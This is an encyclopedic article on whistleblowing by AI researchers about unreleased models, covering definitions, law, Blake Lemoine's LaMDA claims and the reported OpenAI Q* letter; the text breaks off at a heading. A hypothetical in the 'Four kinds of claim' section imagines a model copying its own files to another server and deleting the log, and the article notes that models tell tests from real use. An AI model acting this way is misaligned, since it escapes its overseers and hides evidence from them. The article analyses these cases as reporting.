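# Whistleblowing by AI researchers about the capabilities of unreleased systems

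## What counts as whistleblowing about an AI system's capabilities

Companies that build artificial intelligence usually have better systems than the ones they sell. Since 2022, some people who worked on such unreleased systems at Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and elsewhere have said publicly that the models were more advanced, or more dangerous, than outsiders knew. A few have said that a model was weaker than its maker claimed. Journalists, and sometimes the speakers themselves, tend to call all of this whistleblowing, though the word hardly fits some of the cases. Whether it fits affects how the law can help the speaker and how others could check the claim.

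### From training to release

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run this data through the model for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in how to respond to users. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward outputs that people or automatic checks approve, run tests, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. They then build a system around the model, with a chat window,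 filters against harmful requests, and tools such as web search, and deploy it to their own staff, to customers, or to both.

Staff can use the model well before the end of this sequence, because each round of post-training produces a version they can try. The order of the work therefore creates some gap between the models staff can use and those the public can use, and this gap is not by itself evidence of concealment. A company is often already training or testing its next model on the day it releases one, and a company that tests more carefully will, other things being equal, have a larger gap.

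An internal model is one that people inside a company can use but the public cannot. A public model is one that outsiders can use, free or paid. The release lag is the time between a model's first working internal version and its public release (about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4). The capability gap is the difference in ability between a company's best internal model and the best public model, using the same measure on the same date.

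Internal deployment, a company's use of its own model for real work such as coding or research, is a more contested term. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reserve it for systems that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this excludes models that do sensitive work inside a company but are also on sale. They would call systems that only the developer can use "unreleased" and any model that does such work "internally deployed". Their definitions are more useful for judging what insiders say, because a warning about what a model does in the company's own code still matters after the model goes on sale.

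Companies can deliberately widen the gap between their internal and public systems. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its maker in that role than as a product, and Stix and colleagues add that holding it back also keeps it from competitors. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what companies would do with such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and these answers are forecasts. One participant described a middle course in which the company never releases its large model but uses the model's outputs to train cheaper ones for sale, a technique known as distillation. Participants also described pressures toward release or disclosure, including the need to earn money, a culture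 of boasting, and staff who leak milestones.

Even when a model is on sale, the version used inside the company may be different. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and may let internal systems read private code or launch training runs. An employee and a customer can therefore use the same product name for systems with rather different capabilities.

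Outsiders can learn about a public model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but according to Kwon and Casper, they learn about an internal one only when the company chooses. The disclosure gap is the difference between what a company's internal models can do and what the company has said they can do. It is easy to confuse with the capability gap, but one can be large when the other is small. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a leap in the model's ability to attack computer systems, so the public could read about Mythos before it could use it. A disclosure gap also exists when a company claims more than its model can do.

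### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from the management scholars Near and Miceli. *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) defines it as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act on it. The practice need not be a crime, and the listener can be a board member, a regulator or a newspaper. The whistleblower must also lack the authority to put the matter right, so a chief executive who hints at an unreleased system's capabilities does not qualify. Some earlier writers had counted only external complaints, but Near and Miceli saw no firm evidence that internal complaints were different. Later data suggest they were right to include both. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and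 Baker, 2026) examined well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that half first reported to someone inside the organisation, while more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it.

The difficult term in the definition is "illegitimate", which Near and Miceli use in Max Weber's sense: a practice is legitimate if an organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. An employee who argues against a legitimate decision is a dissenter, not a whistleblower. Keeping an unfinished product secret is a widely accepted business practice, so an engineer who reveals that the next model is far better than the present one seems to have exposed only a product plan. To count as whistleblowing, the disclosure must expose something the company does, such as hiding a danger from a regulator or skipping tests it promised to run. The model's capabilities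 are then evidence for the complaint.

Not every theory of whistleblowing requires wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* contrasts the philosopher Richard DeGeorge, whose account is based on the harm a firm causes, with others who focus on the wrong it does. On DeGeorge's account, a researcher who believes that an internal model could help somebody build a weapon has grounds for whistleblowing even if everyone at the company has behaved well. Michael Davis thinks the point of whistleblowing is to escape complicity in a serious wrong. His account covers only people who still work for the firm, which would exclude Edward Snowden, who exposed the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, and every AI researcher who resigned before speaking. Near and Miceli's broader rule on membership seems better for AI, where people so often speak as they leave.

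A leak is an unauthorised or accidental release of confidential information, whatever its motive. The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, a collaboration with the Government Accountability Project, distinguishes leaks from whistleblowing mainly by content: a whistleblower's information shows serious wrongdoing or abuse of trust, while a leaker's exposes an organisation's inner workings. It also describes leakers as anonymous, but this is a weaker test because a frightened whistleblower also has reason to hide. Some leaks are whistleblowing, but posting a screenshot of a benchmark chart for fun is not. Occasionally, an executive is behind an apparent leak because they want the news made public without being named as the source.

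A researcher who quits and publishes an explanation uses both "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up), terms that Near and Miceli borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman. Whether the resignation statement amounts to whistleblowing depends on whether it contains any information. "I no longer trust the leadership" contains very little. Contracts make this harder to judge. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing an employer's confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a present or former employer. Outsiders can't tell from a vague statement whether the researcher was bound by a contract or had little evidence.

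An open letter collects signatures in support of a demand and may not disclose any confidential information. Authorised disclosure, in which a company chooses or is obliged to publish information about an internal model, is the furthest from whistleblowing. It usually takes the form of a system card or risk report, which describes the model's tested abilities, behaviour and risks. An employee who writes one is doing their job, even if the contents are alarming.

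### Why the law fits capability claims badly

Legal protection is mostly narrower than Near and Miceli's definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, explains that existing laws tend to protect a disclosure only if it concerns a topic the law covers and the employee follows the legal reporting procedure. In many sectors, those topics centre on breaches of law. The report's example of conduct that falls outside them is a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which breaks a promise and may be dangerous but may not be illegal.

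A bare statement about capability is even harder to count as whistleblowing. Building a very capable model is not an offence, and keeping quiet about it often isn't either. In the 30 cases Beri and Baker studied, the most common wrongs were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%). Complaints like those can be judged against a standard, such as that accounts should balance or that a plant should meet certain requirements. At least 90% of the whistleblowers also knew the general scope of the wrong they reported. Someone who has watched one startling demonstration of a new model has no such standard and may not know the scope of what they are reporting.

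Broader wording would help only partly. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) that rules on public-health dangers might cover certain catastrophic risks from AI, but less clearly the risk that a system becomes too good at persuasion. Disclosing what a model can do may also give away a trade secret, because that information is commercially valuable. An accountant who reports fraud mostly doesn't face this problem, and Transformer treats executives' fear of such disclosures as reasonable. Going straight to the public is even riskier, because the law rarely protects people who leak in the public interest and often forbids them from doing so, according to *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech*, an article on whistleblowing law.

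An employee can sometimes recast a concern about a model's capabilities as a report of financial misconduct. "The model is far stronger than we have said" can become "the company has misled its investors", and American protections for people who report such misconduct might then apply. But recasting makes the claim harder for others to assess later, because the legally safest version may not be the one the employee most wanted to make. Newer statutes, starting with California's SB 53 of 2025, cover some AI dangers directly.

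### Four kinds of claim

Insiders make four kinds of claims about models, and outsiders could check some much more fully than others. Suppose a company has an unreleased model called Heron.

An engineer says that Heron, an unreleased model, can break into a hospital's network unaided and that no public model can. This is a claim about capabilities, and an outsider with access could test it by giving Heron and the public models the same tasks. Without access, the outsider has to wait for the release. Even then, a failure would not prove the engineer wrong, because the company may have released a smaller distilled model, added filters, or given the internal version more computing power. Success on a published test can also be weak evidence, because the model may have trained on the questions, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination.

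Claims about how a model behaves, and whether people can control it, are harder to check. A safety tester says, for example, that Heron copied its own files to another server during a trial and deleted the log. The behaviour may be rare, or may depend on tools that only the internal version had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a clean result in an outsider's test is weaker evidence against the claim. The best evidence is the record of the original trial, which the company holds. Outsiders can sometimes test internal systems, but only with the company's consent. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

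A third employee says that Heron is conscious and dreads being switched off. This is a claim about what the model is. An outsider could check that the conversation behind the claim took place, and whether Heron gives the opposite answer when the questions are worded differently. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so releasing Heron publicly would not settle whether the claim is true.

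Finally, a data engineer says that Heron's record score on a mathematics exam came from training on the exam paper. Claims about where a model came from, or how its makers obtained its scores, are often the easiest to test once the model is public. Outsiders can give it new questions of the same difficulty and see whether its score collapses. A collapse would be strong evidence that the exam was in the training data, though not that anyone put it there deliberately. Other claims of this kind, such as the claim that Heron is a rival's model under a new name, may need internal records to test, and companies publish little about their data. A 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues gave major developers an average score of 32% for openness about where their training data came from.

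Insiders' statements often mix different kinds of claims. An insider may be right that a model has a new ability but wrong that nobody can control it, so evidence for the first claim should not count as evidence for the second.

### The main cases

- 2022–2023: Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, and the language model LaMDA.
- 2023: the reported letter to OpenAI's board about a project called Q*.
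- 2024: the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and OpenAI's exit agreements.
- 2025: insiders' claims that models at xAI, Meta and Huawei fell short of what the companies said.
- 2026: warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

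## Google and LaMDA: Blake Lemoine's claims, 2022–2023

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot system, was sentient. Google fired him the following month. By the end of the year he was also saying that Google's unreleased technology was well ahead of anything the public could use. That claim attracted far less attention, probably because he was already known for saying a chatbot was sentient. Unlike the claim about sentience, much of what he said about Google's technology can be compared with what the company has since published and released.

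### Lemoine's report and his dismissal

Lemoine joined Google in 2015. He worked mostly on search and helped develop an algorithm for reducing bias in machine-learning systems, before moving to Google's Responsible AI group during the pandemic. In 2021 Google was deciding whether LaMDA was safe enough to put into products. Lemoine told Futurism in April 2023 that the safety team needed someone to test it for bias, and that his manager offered him for one quarter. He had tested chatbots for the same laboratory since 2016, but he was never on the team that built LaMDA, which is a reason for caution about his later statements on its inner workings.

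Lemoine described how he tested LaMDA in a Mind Matters News podcast interview, *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*, first released in March 2023 as *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience*. He would ask LaMDA to finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then change one detail, such as the man's age or race, to see whether the ending changed. He also asked it to play a religious official in various countries and say which religion it followed. For Israel, where any single answer would show some bias, LaMDA chose the Jedi order. Lemoine took this as a deliberate joke to avoid an awkward question.

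Tiku (2022) made the case public in a Washington Post article, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. According to the article, Lemoine began these conversations in autumn 2021. When he and LaMDA discussed religion, its replies turned to its own rights and personhood, and he pressed further. One exchange changed his mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot must protect itself unless that conflicts with human orders or safety. Lemoine had thought the law made robots into slaves. LaMDA's reply was a question about whether a butler is a slave. Lemoine answered that a butler is paid, and LaMDA's next reply was that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine, an ordained Christian mystic, told Tiku that he had concluded in his capacity as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and had only afterwards tried to prove it by experiment.

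In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", written with a colleague. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Lemoine said the leave was connected to an investigation of ethical concerns he had been raising (CNN, 2022). Before he lost access to his account, he told a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to look after it, but nobody replied. Tiku's article appeared on 11 June, and Lemoine published the interview with LaMDA the same month.

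Google fired Lemoine on 22 July 2022. Kantrowitz (2022) learned of the firing from Lemoine and reported it within hours in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*. Google said it fired him for persistently breaking employment and data security rules, including the duty to protect product information. It also called his claim "wholly unfounded". In a statement included in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* (2022), Google said that LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews and that the company had spent months trying to explain to Lemoine why he was wrong.

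A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, added in Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims about it. This is some evidence that Lemoine's reaction was unusual, though he was less isolated than Gabriel's statement suggests. Two days before the Post article, Agüera y Arcas, who had helped reject Lemoine's report, wrote in the Economist that neural networks were moving towards consciousness and that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when he talked to LaMDA.

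Lemoine gave two answers to the charge that he broke confidentiality. TechPowerUp reported his claim that he had merely shared a conversation he had had with a co-worker. That defense works only if LaMDA can be a co-worker, which is the point in dispute. His other answer was better. He told Mind Matters News that once a company begins to create intelligent entities, the decision is no longer a private one, and that Google should not have a monopoly on it. This argument doesn't depend on LaMDA having feelings, but with it Lemoine was justifying breaking the rule, not denying that he had. The document he published was headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know".

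Lemoine behaved much like a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition. He complained to his superiors, then to Congress, then to a newspaper. But the transcript shows no broken rule or promise, so it is harder to say what wrongdoing he exposed. One of his less famous complaints fits the definition better. He told Futurism he had warned Google that, as a side effect of being trained to help people with their needs, LaMDA tended to treat mental health as the most important need and so to psychoanalyse its users. He thought people in distress would turn to chatbots that could not handle them safely. This was a specific hazard in a planned product, and a company could have tested for it.

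### How LaMDA worked

LaMDA stands for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In January 2022, five months before the Post article, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models, the largest of which had 137 billion parameters, or weights. Google pre-trained this model on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages, nearly 40 times as much text as it had used for Meena, an earlier chatbot. The training ran on 1,024 specialised chips for about 58 days. LaMDA was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether such models can be conscious, describes LaMDA's design as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT models.

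What set LaMDA apart was the training that followed. Google paid crowdworkers to hold thousands of conversations with it, and paid others to judge whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation, and interesting. Raters were to mark a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. LaMDA then learned to predict these ratings for its own replies, along with a rating for safety. In use, it generated several candidate replies, dropped any with too low a predicted safety rating, and ranked the rest by this score:

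3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would approve the reply on that criterion. The user saw only the top-ranked reply, so every line Lemoine read had outranked the other candidates, based largely on whether it made sense in context and partly on whether it would hold a reader's attention.

Google also connected LaMDA to an information retrieval system, a calculator and a translator. The model drafted an answer, sent queries to these tools, and used the results to revise the draft. In one example, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This was implausible because she first exhibited after the date the paper gives for the end of his career. The searches found no support for the claim, and the final answer mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement instead.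 With the tools, 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world could be traced to a known source.

Thoppilan and colleagues did not require sources for statements that LaMDA made on behalf of an improvised character, such as a claim to have baked three cakes last week. Statements it made to Lemoine, such as "I meditate every day", seem to be of this kind. Google's training for accuracy on subjects such as tennis players and sculptors did nothing to make LaMDA's statements about itself accurate.

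LaMDA was also very good at playing parts. When the researchers began a conversation with a single greeting in the voice of Mount Everest, it answered as the mountain, and raters judged 91% of its messages consistent with the role. Lemoine knew about this ability. In his document, he describes LaMDA as a system that generates personas, whose properties can vary between conversations, and asks whether it makes sense to discuss the sentience of each one separately. The interview opens with a greeting much like the Mount Everest one, in which LaMDA introduces itself as a knowledgeable, friendly and helpful language model.

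Thoppilan and colleagues had foreseen something like Lemoine's reaction, warning that people tend to treat humanlike systems as social beings even when they know the systems are artificial.

### The transcript as evidence

Lemoine's published interview with LaMDA combines nine conversations, though it reads as one. In the method section of *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that four were his own, from 28 March 2022, and that his collaborator held the other five two days later. They cut the text for length, reordered some exchanges, and reworded some of their own questions, marking these as edited. They did not reword LaMDA's replies, but sometimes joined several into one where they had prompted it to continue. They also linked to the full logs so that colleagues could check the result. In a shorter note at the head of the public version, Lemoine mentions the joined sessions and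 the edited questions but not the reordering.

The interview's questions are a bigger problem than its editing, which was open and probably did not change much. Near the start, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. A system trained to give sensible continuations will usually accept a premise like that. Starting from the opposite premise, Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. When she followed his advice on phrasing, the conversation became fluent. His explanation may well be right, but it undermines his own interview, since LaMDA could equally have been acting like a person because he wanted one.

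Some of its answers were also untrue. Asked what gave it pleasure, LaMDA listed time with friends and family. Lemoine later told Mind Matters News that when he asked about this, LaMDA counted its developers among them, with Meena as its mother and AlphaStar, a Google program that plays a video game, as its father. That explanation was also doubtful, and it too came from LaMDA. In another answer, LaMDA offered as proof of its feelings that its code contained variables for keeping track of emotions. Lemoine replied that its code was mostly a network of billions of weights, and that nobody knew how to find feelings there even if they existed. This was one of the few claims LaMDA made about itself that somebody could check, and it was wrong. Lemoine did ask in the same interview whether he might be projecting.

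Most experts who commented thought the transcript was not evidence of sentience. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-generated text. She said children learn language by connecting with their caregivers, while these models learn by predicting missing words. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics until the company fired her in 2021, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. She and her colleague Timnit Gebru had warned Google that people might come to believe such systems were sentient. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Fortune (2022) reported that he also pointed to older chatbots that had fooled people but added nothing lasting to the field, including one that won a 2014 Turing test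 competition by posing as a 13-year-old boy.

Their argument is that LaMDA would have produced much the same interview with or without an inner life. It had learned to continue text that included over a billion conversations, and people often talk about being happy, lonely or afraid of death. Reading the transcript should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether LaMDA was sentient. This is a weaker conclusion than "LaMDA was not sentient". Google's spokesman went further and said of the claim that LaMDA was sentient that there was "lots of evidence against it", but his statement did not describe that evidence.

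Lemoine answered the charge of imitation with an argument taken from Alan Turing. In Turing's test, a judge puts written questions to a person and to a program pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. If judges cannot reliably tell the two apart, Lemoine argued, we must either credit the program with consciousness or admit that we do not know whether other people are conscious, since we judge them by their behaviour too. Robert Marks, who interviewed him for Mind Matters News, objected that convincing output need not correspond to anything real, citing computer-generated photographs of people who do not exist.

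Marks's objection has some force, but a more direct one is that LaMDA had been trained on the words of people who have feelings, which gives us some idea why it talked about them. Nobody has an explanation of that kind for why other people talk about feelings. Lemoine's argument also requires that judges be unable to tell the program from a human, but when Tiku first tried talking to LaMDA, it gave what she described as the mechanical responses of Siri or Alexa.

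### Google's delayed chatbot

Long before Lemoine went public, people inside Google had been arguing about whether to release a chatbot. The fullest account is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 that Fox Business republished. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a side project that became the chatbot Meena. When Google described Meena in a 2020 paper, the team wanted to give outsiders limited access, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, the project's product manager until that year, said Google's leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, joined De Freitas, and with more data and computing power Meena became LaMDA.

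Google introduced LaMDA to the public in May 2021 through a post, *LaMDA*, and a demonstration by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at its annual conference. He played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. 9to5Google noted then that LaMDA was not in any product, though Google planned to use it in its Assistant, Search and Workspace. Engineers tested it in the Assistant, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found Character, a chatbot company, even though Pichai had personally asked them to stay. They told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release their work to the public.

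Their departure is useful evidence because they thought Google was moving far too slowly, whereas Lemoine wanted it to slow down. Yet all three behaved as though Google had an unusually capable chatbot in 2021, and two of them gave up their jobs to build another one.

Google announced a limited public version, AI Test Kitchen, in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA, was going to selected testers. Google opened it to the public on 21 March, 22 months after he had first shown LaMDA on stage.

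Insiders have given several reasons for the delay. Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* (2023), that leaders worried about publicity, above all because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI business, says in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that about half of those at Google were "brutal skeptics" who expected LaMDA to keep inventing facts and thought it would damage the search business. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* (2022) pointed out a financial reason as well, since Google makes its money from advertisements next to search results and these fit awkwardly into a chat.

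In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* (2025), Pichai says that LaMDA still had many problems and that releasing it then would have been risky. He told a podcast in April 2026, as PPC Land reported, that the internal version was "a lot more toxic". Both men's accounts are recollections, and Pichai has reason to present the delay as prudent, while Suleyman has reason to present it as timid. But neither disputes that the chatbot existed and could hold a conversation.

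### "Far more advanced technology"

Futurism interviewed Lemoine in April 2023, about a month after Bard opened to the public. He said that Google still had "far more advanced technology" that it had not released, and that nothing that had come out in the previous 12 months was new to him. Nobody can check the second claim without a list of what he had seen, and he had lost access to Google's systems ten months before the interview. He also made more specific claims in this interview and others.

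| What Lemoine said | Finding |
|---|---|
| Google had a system much like Bard two years before Bard's release | Confirmed |
| LaMDA was qualitatively more advanced than GPT-3 | Unknown, but plausible for conversation |
| Google had a heavily multimodal system connected to its own services | Unknown |
| LaMDA joined all of Google's AI together and never stopped learning | Contradicted |
| Google cancelled a launch in autumn 2022, partly because of his concerns | Unknown, though Google did hold LaMDA back over safety |

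Lemoine was right about Bard. Google had announced LaMDA in May 2021 and built Bard on it, and the Journal's sources say that De Freitas and Shazeer were pressing for a release more than two years before March 2023. The released version was also weaker than the internal one. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023) describes Bard's model as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and promises more capable models later. *Google announces 'Bard' powered by LaMDA* (2023), an online summary of Pichai's announcement, quotes him explaining that this much smaller model needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Google had also published a paper in April 2022 on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest LaMDA. Bard switched to PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023. So when Lemoine spoke, Google had better models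 than the one it was offering the public.

Lemoine told Mind Matters News that companies keep even the existence of their newest technology from the public until they have prepared their story and secured the laws they want. That was not true of LaMDA. Pichai had shown it on stage a year before Lemoine's story broke, and a published paper described its size and training. Google's unreleased models were more capable than those the public could use, but Google hid little about LaMDA and PaLM. Outsiders were, however, unable to test the models for themselves.

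Lemoine's claim that Google could have released something like Bard two years earlier is also debatable. He himself said the company spent those years trying to make the system less biased and less prone to inventing facts, and the published results show why it might have wanted to. In about 30% of its replies in the Mount Everest trial, LaMDA gave facts that raters could not trace to a known source. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots both still made factual errors when the companies previewed them in February 2023.

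The comparison with GPT-3 is harder to judge. Lemoine said that GPT-3, the OpenAI model that outsiders could already use, fell into loops, contradicted itself and confused basic logic, while LaMDA tried to work out the purpose of a conversation and what the other person wanted. LaMDA was the smaller model, with 137 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Thoppilan and colleagues compared LaMDA with its own earlier version and with human crowdworkers, not with GPT-3, but they found that extra training in dialogue made a large difference. Raters judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, and the researchers thought a model without that training might have to be orders of magnitude larger to match it. The original GPT-3 had no such training, so LaMDA may well have been better at conversation. But "qualitatively more advanced" is too strong, because both models were Transformers of similar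 design and size.

Lemoine also told Tiku that LaMDA was the best research assistant he had ever had, with good ideas about how to prove that P = NP (one side of a famous open problem in computer science) and how to unify quantum theory with general relativity. When Tiku asked it for bold ideas on climate change, it suggested public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags. One question proves little, but an assistant with good ideas about quantum gravity ought to have given a better answer.

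In December 2022, Lemoine predicted in TheWrap that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT" if Google released it. Bard's release did not show whether he was right, because Bard ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA. Kantrowitz wrote that Google's chatbot had been as good as ChatGPT or perhaps better, and Suleyman calls LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". Both statements suggest that the models were at a similar level, but neither man gives a test score.

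Lemoine's hardest claim to check concerns a multimodal system, meaning one that handles images or sound as well as text. He told Futurism that the most sophisticated system he ever used could handle both images and sound, and that Google had connected it to Google Books and nearly every other Google service. He said this was the system that had struck him as awake. The LaMDA in the published paper handled only text and had three tools. The Decoder reported that Google was already planning in 2021 to bring a multimodal model called MUM into Search, and Pichai has said that the company designed its Gemini models to be multimodal from the start. A version of Gemini went into Bard in December 2023. This doesn't show that the system Lemoine described existed in 2021 or 2022, but it makes an experimental version believable.

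It is also unclear which system Lemoine was talking to. He wrote in his document that in March 2022 he interviewed a persona labelled "OG LaMDA" through a text chat page, and that the page hid which model was behind it. He named a colleague who would know. He later told Mind Matters News that it was LaMDA 2, the version Google announced in May 2022. Google's records could presumably show whether this was also the multimodal system, but the company has not published them.

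Lemoine's account of LaMDA's structure conflicts with the published one. He told Mind Matters News that LaMDA contained all of Google's artificial intelligence, including the software that indexes the web, analyses YouTube videos and plans routes in Google Maps, with a language model as the front end. He also said that its training never stopped and that switching it off would require powering down all of Google. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a single neural network, a pre-training run of fixed length, and further training on fixed collections of rated conversations. A model like this can seem to learn during a chat because its input includes the earlier messages, but its weights do not change as it talks. Google did retrain LaMDA from time to time, partly in response to Lemoine's bias reports, but this was not continuous learning.

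The paper described its LaMDA as a recipe and not the final version, so a later internal system might have had more parts. But Lemoine was describing LaMDA in general, and he offered no document or name in support. He may have relied partly on the model's own output, which in the interview included the claim that it was "growing and learning more every day". He had already accepted its statements about its friends and family.

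The mistake also weakens his case that LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had "told" him that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and became lonely. When Marks asked how a program could feel lonely while nobody was using it, Lemoine replied that LaMDA was always running because it was made up of all Google's other systems. If the paper is right, LaMDA was not running continuously and so could not have felt lonely when nobody was using it.

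Lemoine told Futurism that Google was on the verge of releasing a chatbot in autumn 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release or just before it, and "deleted" it partly because of safety concerns he had raised. A month earlier, the Journal had reported him as saying that Google considered releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. There could have been two plans, but Lemoine is the only source for either cancellation. He had left Google by July, so he could have known about a decision made in the autumn only second-hand.

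The May version fits more easily with other evidence. Lemoine's document had reached executives in April, and at the conference Google announced the restricted AI Test Kitchen rather than a general chatbot. The Journal also reported, citing current and former employees, that public disputes over AI, including his, had made executives wary of public demonstrations. But Google had been refusing to release the chatbot since 2020, well before Lemoine raised any alarm. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later "in a different world", which suggests that Google had some plan to launch, but not that it cancelled the plan because of an engineer's warning.

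Lemoine also told Futurism that OpenAI had not changed Google's course at all. Nemade, who had run the project, believes Google would have kept withholding the technology without pressure from ChatGPT. The timing supports Nemade's view, since Google had kept its chatbot from the general public for more than two years, then announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release.

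## OpenAI and Q*: the reported letter to the board, 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and four days later the board agreed to take him back. Reuters then reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which they said could threaten humanity. No one has come forward to say they wrote the letter, and no copy has become public, whereas Blake Lemoine made his claims under his own name and published his evidence. OpenAI had published much of the groundwork for Q* six months earlier, and in September 2024 it released a model, o1, that seems to have grown out of Q*.

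### What Reuters reported

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the letter was one item in a longer list of grievances against Altman, which included a worry that OpenAI was commercialising advances before it understood the consequences. The full story appears in RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023). Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not answer questions.

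One of the sources said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify this. The anonymous sources also did not specify what danger the letter described, so the report lacked the letter's central argument.

The story changed slightly as others repeated it. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, at one point describes the board as the letter's sender rather than its recipient. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* attributes to Reuters the further claim that the researchers had asked whether OpenAI was taking the necessary safety precautions. The story RNZ carried does not contain that claim. The claim matters because,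 by Near and Miceli's definition, a letter complaining of missing precautions might count as whistleblowing, while one that merely called a new technique powerful and worrying would not.

The Decoder also summarised a separate report by The Information, a technology news site, about the research, not the letter. According to that report, Q* could solve problems that had not been in its training data. The researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built it on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and a demonstration had been circulating inside the company for weeks. Two more people familiar with the project soon confirmed to Karen Hao of The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematics. The evidence for Q* was therefore stronger from the start than the evidence for the letter.

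### Was there a letter?

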